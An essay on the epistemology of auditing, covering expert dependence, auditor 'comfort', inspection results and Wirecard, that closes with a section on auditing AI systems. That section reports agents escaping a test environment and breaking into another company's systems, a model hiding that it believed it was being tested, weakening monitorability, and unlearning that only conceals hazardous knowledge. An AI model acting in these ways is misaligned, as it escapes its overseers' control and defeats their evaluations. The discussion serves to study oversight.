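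The philosopher John Hardwig considers this kind of case in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). An expert, A, has evidence for a proposition p, and a layperson, B, has none. B has not made the enquiry, may lack the ability to make it, and may not understand why A's evidence supports p. Hardwig argues that B can still rationally believe p if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Otherwise, most of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational, since nobody can check more than a small part of it.

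Hardwig goes further and holds that B should usually not make up her own mind. If p is "Marlow's accounts contain no material misstatement", a shareholder who tries to test it from the published figures has less evidence and less training than Nadia. She can raise objections, such as that a stock figure looks too high, but she has to let someone with an auditor's competence judge them. She can also check one expert by asking another, as patients do with doctors, though she then still depends on experts, in a better-informed way.

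Hardwig's argument requires a chain of appeals to authority to end with someone who has the evidence. Wirecard's shareholders relied on EY, which relied on Citadelle, which had no bank balance to look at. Hardwig accepts that a person can have good reasons to believe an authority's claim even when the claim is false and the authority has no good reasons for it. Some of Wirecard's investors may therefore have been rational to rely on EY, at least until journalists and short-sellers began publishing their doubts.

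Hardwig also holds that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows what A is talking about, not evidence for p. Many readers will find this odd, because if auditors give clean opinions to sound accounts more often than to misstated ones, a clean opinion does make it more likely that the accounts are sound. Hardwig anticipates this objection and replies that B's reasons, whatever one calls them, depend on A's. This weaker point is enough to prevent a common mistake. If a bank, a ratings agency and a newspaper all trust Marlow's accounts because of the same opinion, a shareholder who treats their views as separate evidence is counting Nadia's evidence three times.

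A layperson may refuse to defer if she has reason to think that the expert is biased, lying, protecting colleagues or giving way to pressure. The company pays its auditor, so the auditor's interests differ somewhat from the shareholder's. *Living with Ignorance* discusses this kind of arrangement, in which deception is a possibility to take seriously, though nobody has shown any. Hardwig thinks bias matters less among experts themselves, because their peers will detect it. This is much less true of auditors than of physicists, because audit files are confidential. Another firm cannot read Nadia's working papers and point out that she never wrote to the bank. In a second paper, from 1991, Hardwig put more weight on the expert's character, including honesty, care and a sense of the limits of one's own competence. A shareholder knows little about Nadia's character and may never learn her name.

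Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it. He suggests that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it. An audit partner is in much the same position, and the customary phrase "in our opinion" fits the idea of group knowledge rather well. But the group can know only if somebody in it has done each piece of work, and the partner's signature does not make up for a test that was ghost-ticked, or marked as done when nobody did it.

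### What readers expect

Readers also have to know what an auditor claims in an opinion. The expectations gap is the difference between what the public thinks an audit establishes and what auditors say it establishes. A reader may take a clean opinion to mean the company is healthy and nobody has committed fraud, although the auditor promises neither.

Part of the gap comes from readers' misunderstandings, but auditors also sometimes fall short of their own standards. After a scandal, an audit firm may find it convenient to blame the readers. Some of the sharpest criticism of the Wirecard audit came from other auditors, who had a competitive interest in criticising it but cannot have misunderstood what an audit is. A senior auditor at another firm told the Financial Times that confirming bank balances independently was "equivalent to day-one training at audit school". The head of audit at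 a rival firm asked what investors could trust if they couldn't trust the cash figure.

Michael Power has argued that both auditors and the public benefit from the gap. Auditors can sell a service that the public values highly, then fall back on the narrower definition when something goes wrong. The public can feel that somebody is watching over companies without paying for the much larger examination that would justify the feeling. The claim about auditors is easy to believe, because audit firms lobbied the PCAOB to keep a passage on the limits of an audit. The claim about the public holds only while the accounts are sound. Investors who lost their savings in Wirecard did not benefit from having felt safe, even if thousands of investors in honest companies did.

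### Audit committees

Many companies have an audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts and the audit. Most are non-executives, who don't run the business. Committee members can question the auditor and the managers, which shareholders seldom can. In Britain, the Cadbury Committee recommended audit committees in 1992 to raise standards.

Spira (1998), in *The role of the audit committee within the UK framework*, interviewed people who took part in audit committees and concluded that the committees seek comfort, produce it and pass it to the main board. Members showed their independence by asking questions, but the questions were seldom penetrating. One finance director described assuring members that a risk was "all under control". An internal auditor wanted the committee to ask him to check whether the forecasts behind board decisions had come true, but it never did.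 Spira describes the meetings as partly ceremonial and considers it unproven that the committees raise standards. The appearance of independence still has value, because bankers in a 1994 study that Spira cites lent more readily when an audit committee seemed to guarantee the auditor's independence.

Spira relied on participants' accounts, and finance directors may enjoy describing how easily they handled their questioners. The discomfort can also be real. One committee chairman said he had resigned from another company's board after finding that matters that should have gone to the board were being raised only in the audit committee.

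Committees also get comfort from the company's internal auditors, employees who check its controls. In *Internal audit*, Sarens and co-authors examined four companies and found that committees looked to internal audit for reassurance about risks and the company's culture. The internal auditors provided it through formal reports and informal contact, and could do so because they knew the company and its people well. They also helped to improve the controls in high-risk areas. They have knowledge that Nadia lacks, but they may be vouching for controls they helped to design.

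The comfort can then become circular. Nadia may rate Marlow's controls more highly because Marlow has an active audit committee. The committee is reassured because Nadia's firm has raised no concerns and because internal audit, which knows what Nadia has tested, is content. Each has a reason to trust the others, but possibly none of them has counted the tiles. Power saw a similar danger, which he called a "chain of empty opinions", in a proposal that directors should report on their controls and auditors should then report on the directors' report.

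### Who audits the auditors

If shareholders need an auditor because they cannot simply trust the managers, they may also need someone to check the auditor, and then someone to check that person. Power calls this a regress of mistrust. Each new layer costs money and still leaves someone the shareholders have to believe.

One reply is that the reader doesn't need to trust anyone's character, provided that careless auditors lose more than they save. Suppose a firm could save £40,000 by cutting some tests at Marlow. Those tests have a one in fifty chance of revealing a material misstatement. If the firm skips them, half of the misstatements it misses later come to light, and each of those costs it £10 million in damages and lost clients. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × £10 million, or £100,000, so even a purely selfish firm would do the tests, and the shareholder only has to believe that the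 penalty is real. Outside inspectors strengthen the incentive because they can open files that shareholders aren't allowed to see, and can do so before a company fails.

The reply is sound in principle, and it explains why people can reasonably rely on firms they know nothing about. But it depends on those numbers. If investors recover their losses in only one case in four, the expected loss falls to £25,000 and the firm saves money by cutting the tests. The incentives also apply to the firm, while the person who ticks the box may be a junior who will have left long before any claim comes to court. An inspector who reads a ghost-ticked file has much the same difficulty detecting the problem as the manager who reviewed it.

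Liability claims can also be very slow. In October 2026, more than six years after Wirecard collapsed, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ended the investors' model case against EY, which was meant to settle common questions for thousands of claims at once. Schebitz (2026), in *Wirecard*, explains that claims against the auditor fall outside the old law on model cases. Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reports that the ruling upheld a Munich decision of February 2025 that had made shareholders less hopeful of compensation. According to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026), investors' lawyers still welcomed the ruling because they can now resume their individual suits. The ruling concerned procedure and did not decide whether EY's audits were careless. The criminal trial of Wirecard's former managers has lasted four years, and *WDH/Wirecard* (2026) reports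 that the verdict is planned for 14 January.

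## Whether an auditor's comfort justifies belief

A shareholder has to decide whether to believe an audit opinion years before a court could rule on whether the auditor was careless. The field studies suggest that the auditor signed the opinion because he felt comfortable. A sceptic can argue that this feeling gives her no reason to believe anything about the accounts.

### The sceptical argument

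1. Auditors sign when they feel comfortable.
2. Comfort also responds to things that have no bearing on the accounts, such as a client's manner or a time budget.
3. A conclusion that someone reaches by following a feeling is justified only if the feeling tracks the truth.
4. Auditors seldom learn whether a clean opinion was right, so they have little chance to train the feeling.
5. Comfort alone therefore does not justify the opinion.

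An auditor's comfort tracks the truth to the extent that the auditor feels it when the accounts are sound and not when they are misstated. Suppose 5 per cent of accounts are materially misstated, and auditors become comfortable with 98 per cent of the sound ones and 90 per cent of the misstated ones. Learning that an auditor is comfortable would then lower the chance of misstatement only from 5 per cent to 4.6 per cent. If auditors became comfortable with only 20 per cent of the misstated accounts, it would lower the chance to about 1 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates in real audits.

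The sceptic has good evidence that comfort responds to the wrong things. Rude clients and tight budgets can affect it, and so can the result of a test, by changing how good the auditor thinks the test was. *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures* reports an experiment in which auditors gave a weak test more credit when it came out well. Nadia might estimate Marlow's sales by multiplying the boxes shipped by an average price, a method that could easily be 10 per cent out. If her estimate lands within 1 per cent of the recorded figure, she will probably feel reassured, although the method could easily have missed an error of 5 per cent.

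### What procedures and files add

Auditors cannot sign merely because they feel comfortable. The standards and the firm's own methods require certain work regardless, so even if Nadia trusted Marlow completely on the first morning, she would still have to attend the stock count and write to the bank. These requirements ensure a minimum of checking, provided that somebody really does the work.

The minimum can also create false comfort. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* describes an experiment in which experienced auditors from a Big Four firm used a checklist of the items that a note to the accounts must contain. The checklist had nothing to do with whether the company had chosen a suitable accounting method, but the paper reports that using it biased the auditors' judgement of aggressive accounting.

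Comfort also responds to evidence about the accounts, such as the bank statements that eased Nadia's worry about the housebuilder's debt. An outsider deciding how much weight to give her comfort would have to ask what she had worried about and what ended those worries.

A different reply to the third premise is that a feeling can cause a conclusion without justifying it. A mathematician may believe a theorem because of a hunch and then prove it, and the proof justifies her belief. Similarly, Nadia may sign because she is comfortable, while the evidence in her file justifies the opinion.

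This reply works for much of an audit, but a mathematician can check that a proof is complete, whereas a file of sixty invoices is complete only if sixty were enough. If Nadia stopped testing when she felt comfortable, her comfort also determined what the file leaves out. The file justifies the opinion only if she or a reviewer can give another good reason for stopping there, for example that 299 clean invoices put the error rate below about 1 per cent, or that the debt still at risk is smaller than the materiality threshold.

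### Two auditors with the same file

Suppose Nadia and a colleague, Owen, audit Marlow separately and finish with identical files. They tested the same hundred debts, collected the same bank statements and wrote the same notes, but Nadia is comfortable and Owen is not. If the files contain everything they know about Marlow, they have equally good grounds for signing, and Owen's unease is not evidence about Marlow.

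But few audit files record everything the auditor saw. Owen may have noticed that the finance director began answering a question about credit notes before Owen had finished asking it. He did not write this down and may no longer remember it, but it is evidence that Nadia lacks. His unease may come from that, or he may just have slept badly. He cannot tell which by examining the feeling, so his best course is to look for a problem that could explain it, and he will learn more from an hour checking the credit notes than he did from the unease.

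An auditor who finds nothing wrong but still feels uneasy may be entitled to sign, because the standards require sufficient appropriate evidence, and an uneasy auditor can have that. Comfort is therefore neither necessary nor enough to justify an opinion.

Groundless comfort can also do more harm than groundless unease. Owen loses an hour when his unease is groundless, but Nadia stops working once she is comfortable, and then nobody looks again unless a reviewer happens to ask the right question.

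### A file staged to reassure

Suppose Marlow's finance director has invented some of the sales and hired a former auditor to prepare for Nadia's visit. Every invoice she is likely to pick has an order and a delivery note behind it. The staff answer her questions promptly and admit a few small mistakes, because a perfect record would look odd. Nadia becomes just as comfortable as she would at an honest company, so her comfort cannot help a shareholder tell whether Marlow is honest.

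The sceptic should not claim too much from this case, because the documents fail in the same way as the feeling of comfort. As with Calder, Nadia needs a check that nobody could prepare for, such as the haulier's own records or a call to a customer.

If she makes those checks, she has good grounds for her opinion, even if it is false because the director has also bribed the haulier and the customer. Her grounds are poor if she never makes the checks, even when Marlow is honest and the opinion is true.

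### Tacit knowledge and real doubt

Someone can defend the auditor's feeling as a reason for belief without claiming that every feeling is one. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can put into words. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to list the features they went by. An auditor who has read thousands of contracts may recognise a strange one in the same way. If her unease reliably picks out strange contracts, it is evidence that a contract is strange, even if she can't explain it.

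Some experimental evidence suggests that analysis can make auditors less sceptical. Wolfe, Christensen and Vandervelde (2015), in *Thinking Fast versus Thinking Slow*, asked 85 senior auditors to judge whether an asset might be impaired, meaning worth less than its recorded value. Those who used intuition were more likely to suspect impairment than those who worked through the problem analytically. Wolfe and colleagues treat this as a gain in scepticism, but more suspicion is not the same as more accuracy, since an auditor who suspected every asset would appear the most sceptical without distinguishing impaired assets from sound ones.

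The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce offers a different defence. In an 1877 essay he described belief as a habit that a person is ready to act on, doubt as an uneasy state that she tries to escape, and inquiry as the passage from doubt to belief. On this account, an auditor who works until her unease ends does nothing improper, since everyone who inquires does the same.

Peirce, however, thought some ways of ending doubt were better than others. A person can accept what an authority has laid down, settle on whatever already seems reasonable to her, or follow a method whose steps other people can check. Nadia used all three on the housebuilder's debt, and each relieved her doubt. The firm's checklist was an authority, her manager already believed that builders pay late in winter, and another auditor could look up the bank statement.

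*A pragmatist approach to audit practices* (Eydieux, Tillement and Journé, 2020) applied Peirce's distinction to nuclear safety reviews in France. A company that wants to dismantle a nuclear plant must show the safety authority that the work will be safe, and a public technical institute examines the company's demonstration. The researchers studied two dismantling projects, one mainly from the company's side and one from the institute's, using some 400 documents and 11 interviews.

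In the first project, the company planned to use 80 rope technicians and feared that the regulators would object after it had committed the money, so it sent them an early dossier that the law did not require. In the first draft, an engineer stated bluntly that some standard safety methods could not work on the site. After meetings with the institute, the company rewrote the dossier in the conventional form. The engineer thought that it had gained legitimacy but lost much of its meaning, and joked that a year later even he could not tell what they had wanted to say. The authority raised only minor points.

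In the second, an expert on human factors at the institute interviewed and observed the company's staff to find out, among other things, how the company managed its subcontractors. The engineer who compiled the institute's report put her most original findings in section 5.1.3.9.

Eydieux and colleagues found that both sides mostly worked from theories they already held and then wrote documents that rested on authority. Open inquiry, in which each side lets the other check its reasoning, was "surprisingly absent". They conclude that an auditor's job is to produce doubts, because a decision-maker learns more from a new doubt than from a general endorsement. The study covered only two projects, so it can't show how common the problem is, but its conclusion suggests a useful habit of recording each doubt and what ended it. If Nadia's file did this, a reviewer could see whether her comfort came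 from the bank statement or the checklist.

### When intuition becomes reliable

Psychologists have a fairly clear account of when to trust a professional's feeling. Kahneman and Klein came from rival schools, one documenting biases in intuitive judgement and the other studying skilled decisions in the field, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be predictable enough for there to be something to learn, and the person must have had the opportunity to learn it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback must be immediate and accurate.

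Parts of an audit meet these conditions. When a junior thinks a delivery note looks odd, she can telephone the customer and know by the afternoon whether anything was wrong. After a few hundred such calls, her sense of what looks odd may be quite good. But an auditor gets little feedback on the decision that the whole audit is complete. Suppose Nadia signs 200 clean opinions in her career, 2 per cent of them are wrong, and half of the wrong ones are discovered. She will hear of about two failures, probably years afterwards. A colleague who is wrong twice as often will hear of four on average, but has nearly a one in four chance of hearing of two or fewer. Neither of them could tell from experience which was the better judge of when to stop.

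Auditors also get lopsided feedback. An auditor who raises a suspicion and finds nothing learns within days that she was wrong, as do her manager and an annoyed client. An auditor who wrongly dismisses a suspicion usually never finds out. Auditors learn from this to avoid false alarms, and they may become more confident over a career without getting better at detecting fraud.

### Listening for deception

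An experiment with senior auditors is consistent with this. In *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017), 31 auditors read or listened to chief executives answering analysts' questions. The auditors had 24 years' experience on average, and most were current or retired partners or directors. Each judged four companies from a pool of ten. Five of the ten were honest, and five had later restated their results amid findings of fraud, an investigation or a class action. The auditors knew that half of the pool was fraudulent.

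Half of the auditors also received a short instruction saying that people often feel uncomfortable when they say something they know is untrue, and that this discomfort can help reveal deception. The instruction did not describe how such discomfort sounds.

| | Right about honest companies | Right about fraudulent companies |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 83% | 43% |
| With the instruction | 72% | 70% |

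The auditors without the instruction did no better than chance on the fraudulent companies. They cleared 83 per cent of the honest companies but also 57 per cent of the fraudulent ones, so their reassurance was weak evidence of honesty. If one company in ten were fraudulent, a verdict of "no fraud" from such an auditor would lower the chance of fraud only to about 7 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for the same verdict from an instructed auditor.

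A verdict of "fraud" was equally strong evidence in both groups, since auditors in each were about two and a half times as likely to suspect a fraudulent company as an honest one. The instruction seems to have made auditors more willing to suspect fraud without making their suspicions less accurate, which made their comfort more informative.

Hobson and colleagues attribute the first group's results to what auditors learn at work. They cite research in which auditors who investigated possible fraud received lower performance ratings, and evidence that auditors who report a client's fraud lose the client half the time. The fall from 83 to 72 per cent on honest companies was not statistically significant, but a larger experiment might show that the instruction makes auditors' judgments of honest companies less accurate.

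The experiment also supports the idea of tacit knowledge. Instructed auditors were better at marking the sentences that concerned the fraud, and they flagged sentences unrelated to fraud about as often as the other auditors did. In a separate experiment, accounting students who had worked as audit interns did no better than chance on fraudulent companies, with or without the instruction. The partners apparently had knowledge that the students lacked, but did not use it without the instruction.

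But the researchers had chosen eight of the ten companies because earlier voice analysis found more signs of discomfort in the fraudulent executives than in the honest ones. The instruction therefore directed auditors to a cue that was mostly present. Executives who lie calmly would be harder to catch. The auditors were also not judging their own clients.

### What inspectors find

Inspections give auditors faster feedback than lawsuits do. In the United States, PCAOB staff examine parts of selected audits each year and report those in which the firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence when it signed its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of the six largest firms' inspected audits that had this deficiency.

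| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The inspectors choose most of these audits because they look risky, so the figures do not estimate how often a firm's audits are deficient overall. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors picked only 12 of the 64 EY audits at random, and that all three deficient audits were among those chosen for risk. Results can be much worse for small firms and specialised audits. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits the PCAOB inspected in 2025.

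The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20 to 8 per cent in a single year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that a fall this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times, and expresses doubt that audits improved that quickly. In the meantime, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the dates on the four final reports were spread over nine weeks, whereas all four reports had the same date a year earlier. The post suggests that the board may have removed some of the staff's findings, but says this is speculation.

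EY credits a billion-dollar investment in technology and staff, and the rates at all six firms had already been falling. But the longer record gives reason for some caution about treating any one year's rate as a measure of quality. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, the Big Four's rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022. Either their audits became much worse and then much better within five years, or the rate moved partly because inspectors changed what they looked at and how strict they were.

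The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, uses a different scale, grading audits by how much improvement they need. According to its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), 79 per cent of the 116 audits it inspected needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before, and three needed significant improvements. The 79 per cent figure breaks down into 83 per cent at the six largest firms and 46 per cent at the others, though only 13 audits came from the others. At the six largest firms, the inspectors also sampled lower-risk audits and found no significant difference in quality.

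The firms' explanations for poor audits are close to the sceptic's second premise. The explanations the FRC lists include too much reliance on last year's work, too little attention to areas that seemed routine, and biases towards the familiar and what the auditor already believes. A long and pleasant relationship with Marlow could produce all of these while making Nadia more comfortable every year.

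### Why a deficient audit is not a false account

Inspectors judge the auditor's evidence, so they can find an audit deficient when the accounts are right. If Nadia had accepted the housebuilder's debt on the finance director's word, her audit would have been deficient even if the builder later paid in full.

The PCAOB reports separately on deficient audits in which the opinion proved wrong. Its inspectors found 40 deficient audits at EY in 2023 and 2024 combined. Four led to a corrected report on the company's internal controls, and in one of those four the company also restated its accounts. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, points out that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 resulted in a restatement.

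That figure is only somewhat reassuring, because inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts are misstated. They see the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures, but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. If an auditor never asked for the credit notes, an inspector who reads her file cannot find an error in them. The one restatement in 312 includes only errors that came to light this way, and there may be more.

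If the true rate were one in 312, though, an auditor could sign every opinion without opening a ledger and be right 99.7 per cent of the time. Few people would accept that as auditing, and philosophers use lotteries to explain why. In a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner, a ticket holder who has not yet heard the result of the draw can say that her ticket has very probably lost. She is not entitled to say that it has lost, even though she would have only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong.

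If she then reads a different winning number in a newspaper, she can say that her ticket lost. Yet newspapers may well misprint numbers more than once in 10,000 times, so a high probability cannot be what she was missing before. One common explanation is that the newspaper report depends on the result, while the odds of the lottery do not. Had her ticket won, the paper would almost certainly have printed its number.

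The low rate of restatements is like the lottery odds, because it would be the same whether or not Marlow had invented its sales. An auditor who is comfortable because companies like Marlow are nearly always honest is therefore in the same position as the ticket holder, however likely she is to be right. Good audit evidence is like the newspaper, because it depends on whether the sales were real. If a tenth of Marlow's invoices were false, and Nadia could recognise a false one, she would almost certainly have found some in a random sample of 299.

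Some philosophers reply that a high enough probability does justify belief, and that the ticket holder's reluctance is only a matter of how people talk. A bank that lends to thousands of companies can set its interest rates from averages, but it would not need an auditor for that. It pays attention to the opinion on Marlow because it wants to know about that particular company.

### More auditing after a failed audit

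Michael Power has argued that failed audits tend to lead to more auditing. When a company collapses after a clean opinion, people ask what the auditor did wrong and which rule would have prevented it, but they seldom ask whether any audit could have found the problem.

One of his cases is the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which regulators closed in July 1991 after years of fraud across dozens of countries. Until 1987 two firms divided the audit, so neither saw the whole bank. Price Waterhouse then took over the whole audit and gave a clean opinion on the 1989 accounts, but by the summer of 1991 it had reported enough evidence of fraud for the Bank of England to act. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official inquiry, recommended in 1992 that auditors should have a legal duty to report serious concerns to a bank's regulator. The British government introduced this duty in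 1994, which gave auditors a larger role in supervising banks than they had before the failure.

The new duty addressed a real weakness, since auditors had previously been allowed but not required to report to the regulator. But it helps only once an auditor suspects something. An auditor reassured by BCCI's false loan papers would have had nothing to report. To learn from that part of the failure, somebody had to find out which tests had failed to detect the false papers and whether any affordable test would have exposed them.

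If people blame every failure on a particular auditor, they will never discover a limit in the method. The opposite mistake is to treat a single scandal as proof that audits do not work. Reasonable assurance leaves room for some wrong opinions even when every auditor is careful, so a critic needs to know how often audits fail and how many misstatements auditors corrected before publication, which companies seldom disclose.

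The PCAOB fits Power's claim, because Congress created it in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. More recently, though, after an attempt to abolish it failed, its budget fell by 9 per cent and its staff by about 5 per cent, according to Canadian Accountant. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the chair left in July, and five afterwards. These cuts do not refute Power, because no failed audit prompted them, but they leave auditors with less to learn from.

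American law also restricts what firms can learn from one another. The PCAOB may publish its criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm has not dealt with them within twelve months. If a firm repairs a serious weakness in time, its competitors may never find out that they have the same weakness.

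## What an auditor can find out about an AI system

If Nadia audited an AI model instead of a tile company, she would have nothing like an invoice to look at. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers questions by doing arithmetic with billions of stored numbers called weights. A training process, not the developer, set these weights by adjusting them until the model produced the kind of text the developer wanted. While answering a question, the model also computes temporary numbers called activations. Unlike Marlow's ledger, which has a line for each sale, the weights have no line for a rule such as "do not help with forgery".

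A company may keep an auditor from inspecting a model by withholding its weights and activations. A contract or a law could quickly end that refusal, but neither would help an auditor who has these numbers and still cannot tell from them why the model answers as it does.

### What companies withhold

An auditor with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, she can also examine the model's weights and activations. Some arrangements fall between the two, for instance by showing her the probability the model assigned to each word of its answer.

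Outside investigators may get very little access, even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes what happened after autonomous agents run by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. If Marlow limited Nadia to seven questions and kept her out of its largest warehouse, she would have to consider whether she could give an audit opinion at all.

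Companies have reasons to withhold evidence. A rival could learn from a model's internals, and even someone who can only ask the model questions may be able to extract training data or train a copy on its answers. But an auditor still needs the evidence, however good the reason for withholding it, as EY found with Singapore's bank secrecy laws.

### Evaluators inside the company

One way around this conflict is to let outsiders see secrets that they may not publish. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has tried this with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to that of examiners who work inside large banks. Six METR staff can use the company's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. They also have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR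 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on risk, but it can require some redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

The redactions can be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after the announcement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to describe what it had to leave out, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

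Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Outsiders cannot check how the evaluators interpreted this evidence, which is where they could most easily have gone wrong. Shareholders never see an audit file either, but two auditors will seldom disagree about the balance on a bank statement.

OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire's position is awkward because OpenAI had held talks with it about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Anthropic's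 list of requirements rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate. The American auditing standard requires independence in appearance as well as in fact, which an accounting firm could hardly have when auditing Marlow while negotiating its own sale to Marlow.

Access also has to produce results that others can use. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If only a few people can run a test, outsiders can't check whether they ran it well.

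### Numbers that do not read as reasons

Even if all six could see every weight, they would still face what the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity. In work on computer simulation from 2004 and 2009, he defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. These are roughly the steps she would need to know to judge its result. The process is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know them all. For example, a weather forecast may rest on trillions of simple sums, and a meteorologist could check any one of them but would not live long enough to check them all.

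By the plainer definition, Marlow's accounts are also opaque to Nadia, because she looks at only a few hundred of the 90,000 invoices before signing. A multinational's accounts may be essentially opaque to any one reader, since reading 400 million entries at a minute each would take more than 3,000 working years.

Yet a ledger of that size differs from a model because each entry has a meaning of its own. "Sale to a housebuilder, £6,000" is either right or wrong, and an auditor can find out which by following the audit trail to a delivery note. A thousand auditors could divide the entries among them and add up the errors they found. If they divided up a model's weights instead, they would have nothing to check them against. A single weight of 0.0137 is neither right nor wrong. It may contribute to answers about poetry and to answers about poisons, and its effect in each depends on the other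 weights. Wider audit methods such as random sampling would not put a limit on the total error either, because no one can say what an error in a weight would be.

Some figures in company accounts come from an actuary's model that the auditor cannot rebuild, and a bank might use machine learning to estimate its bad debts. For those figures, the company auditor's position is closer to the AI auditor's. Most ledger entries, though, refer to events outside the ledger.

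Even the connections inside a model can mislead. Models store many concepts in overlapping form to save space. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that two concepts that never occur together in real text can have a large weight between them. The weight looks like part of a mechanism but is useless or even harmful to the model's performance. Nadia would have a similar problem if half the cross-references in Marlow's ledger led to unrelated accounts and nothing marked which ones.

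Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish auditability from explainability. They hold that an outsider can assess a system against a standard whether or not anyone can explain how the system works. This is true of a standard about answers, such as "does not give out home addresses", which an auditor can test by asking for addresses. It is harder to apply to a standard about what the model would do in circumstances nobody has thought to test. Verma and colleagues list the opacity of complex models among the main barriers to auditing them.

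### How far interpretability has come

Humphreys defines opacity relative to a time, so better tools can make a process less opaque. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal numbers do. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a full account of how models work, but this has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic runs monitors built on such tools, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

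One translation method uses two copies of the model. The first learns to turn activations into a description in ordinary language, and the second learns to turn the description back into activations. Researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activations match the originals. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used the method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, which someone reading only its answers would have missed.

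However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so a description might help the partner rebuild the numbers and still mislead a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, and an auditor would have to do the same.

Such tools have become more urgent because models are getting harder to judge from the outside. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer can check it for signs of trouble. But Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has seen a wider decline in its tests of new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports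 from these tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Some researchers think the field gave up on full understanding too early. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that people can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that short descriptions fit neurons and predict when they will respond. Both works come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer, and Cammarata offers the larger claim as a working hypothesis.

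*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested practical uses of neurons, with more modest results. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had retrained. They also helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. An auditor who had only asked the model questions could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

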